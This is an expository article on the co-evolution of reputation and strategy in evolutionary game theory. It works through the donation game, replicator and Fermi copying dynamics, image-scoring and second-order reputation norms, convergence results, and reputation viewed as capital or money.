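# Co-evolution of reputation and strategy in evolutionary games

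## The basic game and the loop between reputation and strategy

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which members play a game with each other and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Biologists first used it to explain contests between animals. Social scientists now also apply it to culture, where people copy behaviour instead of inheriting it. Cooperation is one of its central problems, because a player who gives up some of its payoff to help strangers earns less than one who accepts help and gives none.

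Reputation offers one solution. A player's reputation is the record others hold of its past actions. In the simplest models, it rises when others see the player cooperate and falls when they see the player defect. Reputation affects how much each strategy earns, and so which strategies spread. The mix of strategies in turn determines how much a good reputation is worth. This two-way dependence is the co-evolution of reputation and strategy.

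### The donation game

Most of these models use the donation game, in which one player is the donor and the other is the recipient. The donor can cooperate by paying a cost $c$ to give the recipient a larger benefit $b$, or defect, in which case both get nothing. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, cooperation leaves the donor with −1 and the recipient with 3, for a total gain of 2.

Only the donor has a choice, which makes a single encounter different from the usual prisoner's dilemma, as *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012) points out. The dilemma appears when each player acts once as donor and once as recipient. Adding up the two encounters gives these payoffs for the player in the left-hand column:

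| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

A prisoner's dilemma is a game with the payoff ranking $T > R > P > S$, where $T$ is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, $R$ the reward for mutual cooperation, $P$ the payoff for mutual defection and $S$ the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Here the ranking is $3 > 2 > 0 > -1$. In general it is $b > b-c > 0 > -c$ for any benefit $b$ and positive cost $c$ smaller than $b$. Defecting saves exactly $c$ whatever the other player does. Not every prisoner's dilemma has this property, which keeps the arithmetic below simple.

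*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes the donation game as the standard benchmark for this kind of research. The game is useful because it leaves out direct reciprocity, in which the same two players meet again and repay each other, and isolates the question of how an observer should revise a donor's reputation after seeing one action.

Suppose first that nobody has a record. Players meet at random in a large population, where a share $x$ always cooperates and the rest always defect. Everyone has the same chance $x$ of meeting a helpful donor, so everyone receives $3x$ on average, but cooperators also lose 1 by helping. If 80% of the population cooperates, cooperators average 1.4 and defectors 2.4. Defectors stay ahead by 1 whatever the value of $x$, so they keep spreading even as the population's average payoff, $2x$, falls from 2 towards 0.

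Nowak and Sigmund (1998) also find that unconditional defectors win when the game lasts one round, because there is no later encounter in which a record could matter. Much of the later work builds on their pair of papers, *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*.

Defection is also evolutionarily stable here, meaning that once everyone defects, a small number of players using another strategy cannot invade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the biologist John Maynard Smith's test for this. A strategy passes if it earns more against itself than any newcomer earns against it. If a newcomer ties, the strategy still passes if it earns more against that newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself. Defection passes because a lone cooperator among defectors gets −1, while the defectors get 0 from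 each other. Cooperation fails because cooperators get 2 from each other and a lone defector among them gets 3.

### How strategies spread

Evolutionary stability concerns resistance to invasion and gives no account of how a population gets from one state to another. For large populations with random meetings, the standard tool is the replicator equation, under which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. For the share of cooperators it reads

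$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(\pi_C - \bar{\pi}),$$

where $\pi_C$ is the cooperators' payoff and $\bar{\pi}$ the average. Without records, $\pi_C = 3x - 1$ and $\bar{\pi} = 2x$, so the equation becomes $dx/dt = -x(1-x)$. This is negative whenever both types are present. A population that starts with 90% cooperators has 50% after about 2.2 units of time and under 6% after 5.

In the biological reading of the replicator equation, payoffs are offspring, and children inherit their parents' strategy. In the cultural reading, players copy others who do better. Fontanari (2024) briefly derives the cultural version in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*. A random player compares its latest payoff with that of another random player. If the other earned more, the first copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. As the population grows without limit, the luck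 of individual pairings averages out and the dynamics approach the replicator equation.

On a network, players meet only their neighbours and copy only their neighbours, so population averages are a poor guide. In 1998 Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, used a copying rule that has since become common. A random player X picks one of its neighbours, Y, at random, and adopts Y's strategy with probability

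$$W = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[-(E_Y - E_X)/K]},$$

where $E_X$ and $E_Y$ are the two players' total payoffs and $K$ is the amount of noise. This is the Fermi formula. Take a grid on which everyone has four neighbours and plays both roles with each. If X cooperates and two of its neighbours do too, it receives 6, pays 4 and ends with 2. If Y defects and X is its only cooperating neighbour, Y ends with 3. With $K = 1$, X copies Y with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Y would copy X with the remaining 27%, so players sometimes adopt a worse strategy. At $K = 0.1$ X copies Y almost certainly, and at $K = 10$ the decision is close to a coin toss.

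Fontanari shows that the Fermi formula, being a curve, does not reproduce the replicator equation exactly. The two come close under weak selection, where payoffs only slightly influence copying and the curve is nearly straight over the relevant range. Local copying can sustain some cooperation without reputations. On Szabó and Tőke's grid, cooperators survived in clusters until the temptation payoff reached about 1.85 times the reward for mutual cooperation, at $K = 0.1$. Their game was more favorable to cooperation than the donation game, because a cooperator facing a defector did no worse than two defectors facing each other, and every player also collected a payoff from playing against itself.

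People follow these rules only loosely. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010), 400 students played an anonymous prisoner's dilemma for money in groups of 16, with each student assigned four neighbours on a virtual grid. The chance of switching strategy rose with the neighbour's payoff advantage, and a Fermi curve described the trend. But at the start, copying the best earner nearby accounted for only 62% of choices, and much of the rest looked like random experimenting. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation a quarter of the time, even though they had no cooperating neighbour to copy. Cooperation began near 70% and declined, whether neighbours stayed the same or changed every round, and no stable clusters of cooperators formed. The students also responded to payoffs too strongly for weak-selection results to apply to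 them safely, which is a reason for some caution about the many models that assume weak selection.

### Reputation and the three basic strategies

Defectors do well without records because cooperators cannot direct their help. Reputation makes that possible. In the simplest version each player's reputation is either good or bad and everyone knows it. Three strategies are enough to study what follows:

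- Unconditional cooperators help everyone. Their share of the population is $x$.
- Unconditional defectors help no one. Their share is $y$.
- Discriminators help recipients of good reputation and refuse the others. Their share is $z$.

Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, write out the payoffs for a more general model. With one shared view of everyone's reputation and no mistakes, they reduce to

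$$\pi_X = b(x + z g_X) - c, \qquad \pi_Y = b(x + z g_Y), \qquad \pi_Z = b(x + z g_Z) - c g.$$

Here $g_X$, $g_Y$ and $g_Z$ are the fractions of cooperators, defectors and discriminators who have a good reputation, and $g$ is the fraction in the whole population. Unconditional cooperators help everyone, and discriminators also help players with a good reputation. Cooperators give up some payoff every time they are donors, defectors never do, and discriminators do so only when the recipient has a good reputation.

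Without discriminators ($z = 0$), the reputations drop out of all three formulas and defectors beat cooperators by $c$ as before, so reputation has no effect on which strategies spread. Nowak and Sigmund's simulations support this. When players considered only their own reputation in deciding whether to help, not the recipient's, fewer than 0.1% of encounters ended in cooperation.

### The loop

The game, the reputations and the copying rule together form a loop of four steps.

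1. Others see an action. Player A, as donor, refuses to help B.
2. The reputation changes. Those who saw or heard of the refusal now hold a bad opinion of A.
3. Others treat the player differently. A later meets C, a discriminator, who refuses to help. A saved 1 by refusing B and now misses out on 3.
4. The payoffs change how common each strategy is. If this happens to defectors often enough, they earn less than average and their share shrinks.

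The fourth step feeds back into the first because a new mix of strategies changes the actions others see. The new mix also affects the third step, because refusing to help reduces A's later payoff only if A meets a discriminator, and the chance of that depends on $z$.

In one example, the population is 30% cooperators, 20% defectors and 50% discriminators, and a player's reputation depends only on whether it helped the last time it was donor. Everyone starts with a good reputation and acts as donor once per round. After the first round, the defectors have lost their good reputation, and 80% of players still have one. In the second round, some discriminators meet defectors, refuse to help them and lose their own good reputation, which lowers the share to 70%. The share then falls to 65% and 62.5%, and settles at 60%. At that point cooperators earn 1.4, discriminators 1.2 and defectors 0.9.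 The average is 1.2, so cooperators gradually replace defectors.

If the mix changes to 50% cooperators, 30% defectors and 20% discriminators, reputations settle at a similar level, with 62.5% of players good. But defectors earn 1.5 and cooperators 1.1, so defectors spread. Everyone still knows exactly who the defectors are, but there are too few discriminators for a bad reputation to lower their payoff enough.

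Both calculations let reputations settle while strategies stayed fixed. This separation of time scales, which Kessinger and colleagues call a standard assumption, treats reputations as changing quickly and strategies as changing slowly. It greatly simplifies the mathematics, because for any mix of strategies one can work out the reputations first, insert them into the payoffs, and then follow only $x$, $y$ and $z$ with the replicator equation.

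The assumption is plausible where people interact often and rarely change strategy, but less so where they change strategy every few interactions. A cooperator who began defecting would then still receive help for a while because of its old reputation, so payoffs calculated from settled reputations would understate the benefit of defecting.

### Where the idea came from

The biologist Robert Trivers set out the theory of reciprocal altruism in 1971, mainly for pairs who return each other's favours. Nowak and Sigmund recount that he also mentioned a "generalised altruism", in which someone who has received help goes on to help a third individual, whether or not that individual has a good record. Trivers came closer to the idea of earning help through reputation in a 1985 book, where he speculated that third parties might return a helper's favour.

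The biologist Richard Alexander developed this idea much further and coined the term indirect reciprocity for receiving help from third parties because one has helped others. In *The Biology of Moral Systems*, Alexander (1987) made it the basis of a theory of morality. In his theory, members of a group continually assess and reassess one another, and moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity. He thought indirect reciprocity grew out of direct reciprocity once other people were watching.

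The economist Robert Sugden gave the idea a more exact form in a 1986 book. In his game, one random player needs help in each round and all the others can contribute, as in a mutual insurance scheme. Everyone starts in what he called good standing and keeps it by helping others who are in good standing. Players can refuse to help someone who has lost good standing without losing their own, a provision that Nowak and Sigmund's simpler rule lacks.

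In 1989 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied an early evolutionary model of indirect reciprocity, in which players are arranged in loops and help passes from one to the next until it returns to the first donor. Cooperation needed small, closed and long-lasting loops, so they thought it unlikely to evolve this way. Nowak and Sigmund attributed this result to the model's lack of reputations.

Nowak and Sigmund's first model, published in 1998, had 100 players, each with a numerical reputation that started at zero, rose by one each time the player helped and fell by one each time the player refused. Each player's strategy was a threshold $k$, and the player helped anyone whose reputation was at least $k$. Very low thresholds meant unconditional cooperation and very high ones unconditional defection. In each generation 125 random pairs met, so a player had 2.5 encounters on average, and players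 then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. In the run they describe, which began with a random mix of strategies, only $k = 0$ remained after 166 generations. Players with this threshold help newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as refused.

The benefit was ten times the cost and every player knew every other player's reputation, which favored cooperation. However, 2.5 encounters are far too few for reputations to settle. Direct reciprocity cannot explain the result, because the same two players almost never met twice. In their second paper, Nowak and Sigmund reduced the scores to good and bad and the strategies to the three above, which made the model simple enough to solve with the replicator equation.

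## How cooperation and defection change a reputation

If strategies change slowly, one can hold their shares fixed and follow reputations alone. Where reputations end up then depends on the updating rule. Under the simplest rules, called first-order, observers look only at the donor's action and ignore who the recipient was. In image scoring, the basic example, any cooperation raises the donor's reputation and any defection lowers it. Modellers have turned this idea into several formulas, and the same behaviour can produce an average reputation of 0.6 under one and 0.95 under another.

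### Three versions of image scoring

The unbounded score is the one in Nowak and Sigmund's first model. If it is $s$ before a player acts as donor, then afterwards it is

$$s' = \begin{cases} s+1 & \text{after cooperation,}\\ s-1 & \text{after defection,}\end{cases}$$

and the recipient's score stays the same. Their simulations kept scores between −5 and +5. Without limits, a player who cooperates with probability $p$ moves by $2p-1$ points per action on average, so the score has no level at which it settles. After 100 actions, a player who cooperates 60% of the time averages +20 and one who cooperates 40% of the time averages −20. If others help anyone with a score of at least 0, the 60% cooperator then qualifies for help with a probability of about 98%, and the 40% cooperator with a probability of about 3%.

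At the opposite extreme, the last-action mark depends only on what the player did the last time it was donor. The reputation $R$ is 1 (good) if the player cooperated and 0 (bad) if it defected. A player who cooperates 60% of the time therefore has a good reputation 60% of the time, and its average reputation is 0.6.

Between the two lies the bounded score, which moves by a step $d$ and stops at 0 and 1:

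$$R' = \begin{cases} \min(1,\,R+d) & \text{after cooperation,}\\ \max(0,\,R-d) & \text{after defection.}\end{cases}$$

With $d = 0.1$ there are eleven levels. Let $w_i$ be the share of time the player spends at level $i$. In the long run, the player must move up from one level to the next as often as it moves back down, because otherwise its share of time on one side would keep growing. This gives $p\,w_i = (1-p)\,w_{i+1}$, so each level has $p/(1-p)$ times the weight of the level below it. For the 60% cooperator this ratio is 1.5, which makes the weight of the top level about 58 times that of the bottom level. The player spends roughly 34% of its time at the top and 0.6% at the bottom, and its average reputation is about 0.81. The same calculation gives about 0.19 for the 40% cooperator, so a difference of 0.2 in the rate of cooperation produces a difference of more than 0.6 in average reputation.

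The smaller the step, the larger the exaggeration:

| Step $d$ | Number of levels | Average reputation at 60% cooperation | Average reputation at 40% cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.025 | 41 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With a step of 1, the bounded score has two levels and is identical to the last-action mark. With very small steps, players end up near the top if they cooperate more than half the time and near the bottom if they cooperate less.

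These averages assume that the player decides at random each time, but a player could instead cooperate 60 times in a row, defect 40 times in a row, and repeat this cycle. With $d = 0.1$, the score climbs to 1 in ten actions, stays there for fifty, falls to 0 in ten, and stays there for thirty. Its average is exactly 0.6. Accumulation exaggerates differences only when cooperation and defection alternate quickly enough for the score to average over them.

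This matters for interpreting the network models, where players usually keep one strategy until they copy another. Feng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *An evolutionary game with reputation-based imitation-mutation dynamics*, used a score between 0 and 2 that starts at 0 and changes by a fixed amount, set to 0.05 in many of their runs. That step gives 41 levels, so a player cooperating at random 60% of the time would average 95% of the maximum. But a player who always cooperates reaches 2 after 40 updates and one who always defects stays at 0, so the score in such a model mostly measures how long a player has kept its current strategy.

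Many models with fine-grained scores still convert them into good and bad before anyone decides whether to help. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), observers keep an integer score between −$R$ and $R$ for each player and count everyone at 0 or above as good. The paper combines these scores with rules more elaborate than image scoring, but the same arithmetic applies. With eleven levels from −5 to +5, a player who cooperates 60% of the time counts as good about 92% of the time, and one who cooperates 40% of the time counts as good about 12% of the time. Schmid and colleagues point out that finer scores make the good/bad label less sensitive to single actions.

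Reputations with a longer memory are slower to reflect a real change in behaviour. Under the last-action mark, a single refusal makes a long-standing cooperator bad. Under a bounded score with $d = 0.1$, the same player needs ten refusals to reach the bottom. Under the unbounded score, a player with 20 points can refuse twenty recipients and still qualify for help from everyone with a threshold of 0. With a longer memory, players must therefore interact more often between changes of strategy for the separation of time scales to be a reasonable assumption.

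The number of levels in a reputation score can also affect which strategies survive. Tanabe, Suzuki and Masuda (2012) note in *Indirect Reciprocity with Trinary Reputations* that most earlier theory used two levels for mathematical convenience, and that image scoring is unstable in that theory even though people in experiments seem to use it. In their three-level model, image scoring can support cooperation under mild conditions.

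### Steps of unequal size

All of these formulas move a reputation by the same amount wherever it stands. Xie and Szolnoki (2025), in *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol*, argue that this is unrealistic, because people build a good name slowly and can lose it with one act. Their model concerns a group game, but the updating rule works equally well for two players. Reputation lies between 1 and 10 and changes by

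$$\Delta R = \begin{cases} \delta\,(1 - R/10) & \text{after cooperation,}\\ -\delta\,R/10 & \text{after defection.}\end{cases}$$

With $\delta = 2$, a player with a reputation of 9 gains 0.2 by cooperating and loses 1.8 by defecting. After one defection, it must cooperate five times to get back to 9. A player with a reputation of 2 gains 1.6 by cooperating but loses only 0.4 by defecting.

This rule reflects average behaviour more accurately than the bounded score does, although it looks more severe. A player who cooperates with probability $p$ changes its reputation by $\delta(p - R/10)$ on average, which is zero at $R = 10p$. The 60% cooperator therefore settles around 6 and the 40% cooperator around 4, so the rule does not exaggerate the difference between them. This is because the formula is in effect a weighted average of past actions, in which older actions count for less. With $\delta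 = 2$, each new action has a weight of 20%, and the weights of all earlier actions shrink by a fifth. With $\delta = 10$, only the last action counts, so the rule is the same as the last-action mark except for the floor at 1.

The formula may not capture the fragility that Xie and Szolnoki describe, in which reputation is hard to build and even harder to repair. Gains near the bottom of the scale are as fast as losses near the top. A persistent defector at 1 passes the midpoint of 5 after three cooperative acts, while a perfect cooperator at 10 needs four defections to fall below it. For trust to be harder to repair than to lose, losses would have to be larger than gains at every reputation level, but under this formula they are larger only above 5.

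Other models make the size of the step depend on what the partner does. In Yue, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evolution of Cooperation Based on Adaptive Reputation Threshold and Game Transition*, players on a network play with all their neighbours and add up the changes, again within limits of 0 and 2. For each neighbour, the change is

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
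| **Player cooperates** | $+\delta$ | $+2\delta$ |
| **Player defects** | $-2\delta$ | $-\delta$ |

The assumption is that observers react more strongly when a player's action differs from the partner's. Cooperating with a defector therefore raises a player's reputation by twice the usual amount, and defecting against a cooperator lowers it by twice the usual amount. The rule is not strictly first-order, because it depends on the partner's action as well as the player's own, but the partner's reputation has no effect. A player who refuses to help a defector loses reputation under this rule too, but more slowly.

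How often a player must cooperate to earn a good reputation therefore depends on how often its neighbours cooperate. Suppose a player cooperates with probability $p$ and its neighbours with probability $m$, independently. The player's reputation then changes by an average of $\delta(3p - 1 - m)$ per neighbour, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $(1+m)/3$. If the neighbours cooperate 80% of the time, a player must cooperate 60% of the time to keep its reputation steady on average. If they cooperate 20% of the time, 40% is enough, and the reputation of a player who cooperates 60% of the time rises towards the maximum.

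Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions*, leave the player's own action out of the reputation update. A player's reputation changes by a random amount whose average depends on how many of its neighbours cooperate: −0.2 if none do, 0 for one, 0.1 for two and 0.3 for three or more. The idea is that people judge others by their surroundings. On average, a defector with three cooperating neighbours gains reputation at the fastest rate, and a cooperator surrounded by defectors loses it. This removes the most direct reputational reason to cooperate. A player's strategy can still affect its reputation through its neighbours, who may copy the strategy and so change how many of them cooperate.

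Their scores also have no upper limit. After 2,000 steps the average was about 275 on a square grid and about 85 on a small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few long-distance ones. To keep such large scores from overwhelming the payoffs, Zhang and colleagues convert each score into a payoff multiplier that levels off at 4. A score of 85 gives a multiplier of 3.985 and a score of 275 gives 3.995, so a score can keep growing long after the increase makes any practical difference to the multiplier.

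### Rules that change the recipient's reputation

So far, only the donor's reputation has changed after an encounter. Psychologists have also found that people think better of victims of crime, which is called the virtuous victim effect. For this reason, Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, let an encounter change the recipient's reputation too. An observer updates the donor's reputation with probability $\lambda$ and the recipient's with probability $1-\lambda$, then shares the new opinion with everyone. The judgment can depend on both players' reputations, so the rules they study are not first-order.

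The important case is when a good player refuses to help a player with a bad reputation. Glaubitz and Fu call a norm forgiving if this refusal restores the recipient's good reputation, as if the recipient had now been punished for its earlier behaviour. Under unforgiving norms, the recipient keeps its bad reputation until it cooperates.

Forgiving and unforgiving norms differ most clearly in how they treat a single unconditional defector among discriminators who nearly all have good reputations. Under either norm, the defector becomes bad whenever observers update it as a donor. Under a forgiving norm, it is good after every update as a recipient, because being refused help restores a good reputation and receiving help preserves one. Its reputation therefore depends only on the role in which observers last judged it, and it is good a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the time. At $\lambda = 0.8$, the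 defector is good 20% of the time, even though it never helps anyone. Under an unforgiving norm, it is never good for long, because recipient updates leave a bad reputation unchanged.

Forgiving norms lose less cooperation when observers make mistakes. If observers wrongly assign a bad reputation at a small rate $\mu$, cooperation falls by about $\mu$ under forgiving norms and by about $\mu/\lambda$ under unforgiving ones, where victims of a mistake have to wait for a chance to act as donor. With errors of 1% and $\lambda = 0.5$, the losses are about 1% and 2%. However, forgiving norms resist defectors only if $b/c$ exceeds $1/\lambda$, while unforgiving ones need a benefit only slightly above the cost. For $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, forgiving norms resist defectors as long as more than a third of all updates concern donors.

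### Where reputations settle

A discriminator's reputation depends on the reputations of the recipients it meets, so in a mixed population one cannot work out each player's reputation separately. The last-action mark makes the problem easy to solve. Let $g(n)$ be the fraction of players with a good reputation after round $n$, and let everyone act as donor once per round. The unconditional cooperators, a share $x$, are always good afterwards. The unconditional defectors are always bad. The discriminators, a share $z$, are good if they met a good recipient, which happened with probability $g(n-1)$. Hence

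$$g(n) = x + z\,g(n-1).$$

Setting $g(n) = g(n-1) = g^*$ gives the level at which reputations stop changing:

$$g^* = \frac{x}{1-z} = \frac{x}{x+y}.$$

The limit is the share of cooperators among the players who do not discriminate; the discriminators have dropped out. In the earlier example with 30% cooperators and 20% defectors, this share is $0.3/0.5$, which is why reputations settled at 60%.

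Discriminators do affect how quickly the population approaches the limit. The distance from the limit is multiplied by $z$ in every round. In that example it halves, and the population comes within one percentage point of the limit in six rounds. With 6% cooperators, 4% defectors and 90% discriminators, the limit is again 60%, but 74% of players are still good after ten rounds, and the population takes about 36 rounds to come within one point. If only a random half of the players act as donors in each round, as in Nowak and Sigmund's first paper, the limit is the same but the approach is slower.

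The formula also shows that a few defectors can do great damage when there are no unconditional cooperators. With 1% defectors and 99% discriminators, the share of players with a good reputation tends to zero, because each refusal leaves another discriminator with a bad reputation, which leads to further refusals. But the decline is slow, and half the players still have a good reputation after 69 rounds.

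Working out such a limit does not prove that reputations reach it under other rules, or when players make mistakes. Most of the literature simply assumed that they did. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, supplied the proof for the five most common rules. They allow two kinds of error: a donor who intends to help may fail to do so, and observers may record the opposite of what they should. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that an intended act of help ends up counting as help, and $e$ the probability that observers misjudge an action. For image scoring, the fractions of good players among cooperators, defectors and discriminators then change according to

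$$\dot g_X = \epsilon - g_X, \qquad \dot g_Y = e - g_Y, \qquad \dot g_Z = \epsilon g + e(1-g) - g_Z.$$

The dots denote rates of change. Setting all three to zero leaves a single solution,

$$g^* = \frac{\epsilon x + e(1-x)}{1-(\epsilon - e)z},$$

which becomes $x/(x+y)$ when there are no errors. The second step of the proof is to check what happens after a small disturbance. Disturbances decay at rates 1, 1 and $1-(\epsilon-e)z$. All three are positive, so reputations return to the solution. The last rate is close to zero when nearly everyone discriminates and errors are rare, which is the slow approach described above.

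With a 2% chance of each error, the population of 30% cooperators, 20% defectors and 50% discriminators settles at 57% good instead of 60%. The other four rules are second-order and differ in how they judge a donor who meets a bad recipient. Morsky and colleagues' formulas, which assume that everyone shares one view of each player, give very different shares of good players for the same population. Under Shunning, where any action towards a bad recipient makes the donor bad, only 8% of players are good. The figure is 75% under Stern Judging, where donors should refuse bad recipients; 77% under Staying, where meeting a bad recipient leaves the donor's reputation unchanged; and 81% under Simple Standing, where donors may treat bad recipients as they like.

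Staying has a second solution, at which everyone has a bad reputation. This solution is unstable because a few good reputations are enough to move the population away from it. The proof also covers private assessment, where observers may disagree, but this requires additional equations for how often two observers share an opinion. The proof assumes a very large population and a single observation per update.

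A different argument covers more complicated rules, provided that everyone acts in the same way. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, consider all rules up to the third order, which can also depend on the donor's previous reputation. Each update involves one donor and one recipient, so the rate of change of the good fraction is a quadratic function of that fraction. Because of assessment errors, the rate is positive when nobody is good and negative when everybody is. A quadratic that starts above zero and ends below it crosses zero exactly once in between, so there is only one resting point, and it is stable.

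The argument fails in larger groups. With three players per game, the curve is cubic and can cross zero three times. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, found that 12 of the 128 most successful combinations of rule and strategy in three-player games have two stable levels, at one of which almost everyone has a bad reputation. Two-player games may also have exceptions, since Morsky and colleagues mention unpublished work in which third-order rules produce two stable levels. That is compatible with Glynatsi and colleagues' result if the population contains several strategies.

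### When the starting point matters

All these proofs concern reputations with two values. Scores that accumulate can behave differently, even in two-player games under image scoring.

The clearest comparison is a population of discriminators only. With the last-action mark and no errors, the recursion becomes $g(n) = g(n-1)$, so whatever fraction of players is good at the start remains good forever. Nowak and Sigmund studied the same situation with unbounded integer scores. Every player uses the threshold $k = 0$ and helps anyone with a score of at least 0. If $x_i$ is the share of players with score $i$ and $\varphi$ the share with a score of at least 0, then after one round

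$$x_i' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[x_i + \varphi\,x_{i-1} + (1-\varphi)\,x_{i+1}\right].$$

Half the players are recipients and keep their scores. Each of the others gains a point if they meet someone they are willing to help, which happens with probability $\varphi$, and loses a point otherwise.

Everyone helps forever if all players start with a reputation of 0 or above, and nobody ever helps if all start below 0. Nowak and Sigmund found numerically that a mixed population can still reach full cooperation when up to about 73.8% of players start below 0, but ends in universal defection above that share.

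That figure is a maximum, and the scores of the other players matter too. If everyone starts at either −1 or 0, the equation is symmetric between the two groups, so the tipping point is one half. If 60% start at 0, the share of players who qualify for help stays at 60% for one round and then rises to 61.2% and 62.8%. If 40% start at 0, it falls by the same amounts. A population in which more than half the players start below 0 can recover only if some of the others start well above 0, since they can then refuse several recipients and still qualify for help.

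The cause is the same accumulation that turned 60% cooperation into an average reputation of 0.81. The average donor gains points and becomes less likely to drop below 0 once more than half of all recipients qualify for help, but keeps losing points once fewer than half do. Occasional errors rescue players when reputation is a good/bad mark, but they would not do so here. If observers misjudge 2% of actions in a population where nobody helps, a donor gains a point 2% of the time and loses one 98% of the time.

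The effect can persist when scores are limited or a few players use other strategies. In the earlier population of 30% cooperators, 20% defectors and 50% discriminators, with scores from −5 to +5 and no errors, the fraction of players at 0 or above has two stable levels, at about 80% and 31%, with a tipping point near 45%. At the upper level, nearly all the discriminators are good because they meet enough good recipients to make up for the defectors they refuse. At the lower level, nearly all of them are bad. With the last-action mark, the same population reaches 60% from any starting point.

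## What a good reputation is worth

Under image scoring, a player gains a good reputation by giving up $c$ to help someone else. Its only return is a better chance of receiving help later. Cooperation can spread if that later help is worth more than $c$. A good reputation therefore looks like an investment, and economists and biologists have described it as both capital and money.

### Reputation as capital

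Social capital is a loose term for the resources people have because of their relations with others. *A Typology of Social Capital and Associated Network Measures* (Jackson, 2019) divides it into seven kinds. One is reputation capital, which a person or organisation has when others believe they are reliable or that their advice, work or goods are consistently good. Jackson counts any stock, other than land and labour, as capital if people can use it to produce or distribute something. Reputation qualifies because it builds up over time and helps its holder find funding, partners or a job, and it is social because it consists of other people's beliefs.

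The donation game fits this description closely. A donor's record consists of what other people know about the donor's past actions, so help that nobody notices adds nothing to it.

The economist Kenneth Arrow doubted that social ties should be called capital. He thought capital should last over time, require a deliberate sacrifice now for a later benefit, and be transferable to someone else. He argued that social networks mostly don't involve deliberate sacrifice, because people form them for other reasons. Jackson replies that people often do build relationships for gain, and that intention is not essential anyway. A tree planted for its beauty is still capital if its bark later turns out to contain a cancer drug. This reply suits evolutionary models well, because their players plan nothing and a helpful strategy spreads if the players using it gain more from it than they give up.

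Reputation fails Arrow's test of transfer because a player cannot sell or lend its good name. Arrow conceded that skills and education also fail this test, yet economists readily call them human capital.

Reputation also differs from what Jackson calls favour capital, the ability to call on friends one has helped before. Favour capital runs down with use, because someone who keeps asking for favours without returning them eventually loses the friends. Under image scoring, receiving help does not lower a person's reputation.

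### Reputation as currency

Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, argues that a known reputation works like money, which its holder can use whenever they need help. He calls the currency universal because generosity in one setting attracts help in another. Nowak had made a similar comparison ten years earlier, writing that direct reciprocity is like barter and indirect reciprocity is like the invention of money. *The Devil's Dung?* (2025), a study of money as a way of sustaining cooperation, quotes this passage.

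Reputation is like money in one important respect. Barter works only if each of two people has something the other wants, but money lets a baker sell bread to one person and buy shoes from another. Reputation similarly lets a player help one person and receive help from another.

But under image scoring, receiving help leaves the recipient's score unchanged, whereas paying for something moves money from the buyer to the seller. A player with a good reputation can receive help ten times in a row and still have a good reputation, because only its own refusals as donor can damage it. The total amount of reputation can also change. Everyone can have a good reputation at once, whereas with a fixed number of tokens one player can gain a token only if another gives one up.

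The difference affects which players end up without help. In *The Devil's Dung?*, players who trade help for tokens gradually accumulate them. Unconditional defectors run out of tokens and then get no more help from these players. Unconditional cooperators also run out, although they help everyone. Under image scoring, by contrast, unconditional cooperators have the best reputations.

To a defector, a good reputation at the start of the game is still worth about as much as one token. If a coin toss decides in each round whether a player is donor or recipient, and the game is long, a defector is a recipient once on average before its first refusal exposes it. But one defector in eight gets at least three chances to receive help before it has to act as donor, whereas a token buys help exactly once.

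Economic theory often treats money as a crude record of past conduct, which implies that a good public record should work at least as well. In *Money is more than memory*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020) tested this in an experiment where strangers could help each other repeatedly. Only money removed the incentive to free ride. The record was a number that rose when a player gave help and fell when the player received it, so making reputations run down with use would probably not be enough to make them work like money.

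Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, point out that people may also be able to buy a fake reputation without cooperating. If a fake costs less than $c$, a defector can buy one, collect help from discriminators and still help no one. Discriminators can then no longer rely on a good reputation to decide whom to help.

### The return on one act of help

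Nowak and Sigmund worked out when a good reputation is worth having in a model with two strategies. A share $z$ of the population are discriminators and the rest are unconditional defectors. In each round a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient. After each round the game continues with probability $w$, so it lasts $N = 1/(1-w)$ rounds on average. Reputation is the last-action mark, and everyone starts with a good one.

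Discriminators have incomplete knowledge. With probability $q$ a discriminator knows the recipient's reputation, and otherwise it assumes that the recipient is good and helps.

Nowak and Sigmund show that evolution favours this benefit of the doubt. They compare discriminators that differ only in how likely they are to help strangers in the first round, in a version of the game where everyone is both donor and recipient in every round. Suppose one type helps strangers ten percentage points more often than another. It loses an extra $0.1c$ in the first round, but its better reputation brings it an extra $0.1bz$ from discriminators in the second. After that, the two types receive the same payoff. The more trusting type therefore wins if $z$ exceeds $c/b$, which is one third for $b = 3$ and $c = 1$. More trusting types then keep replacing less trusting ones until discriminators help every stranger.

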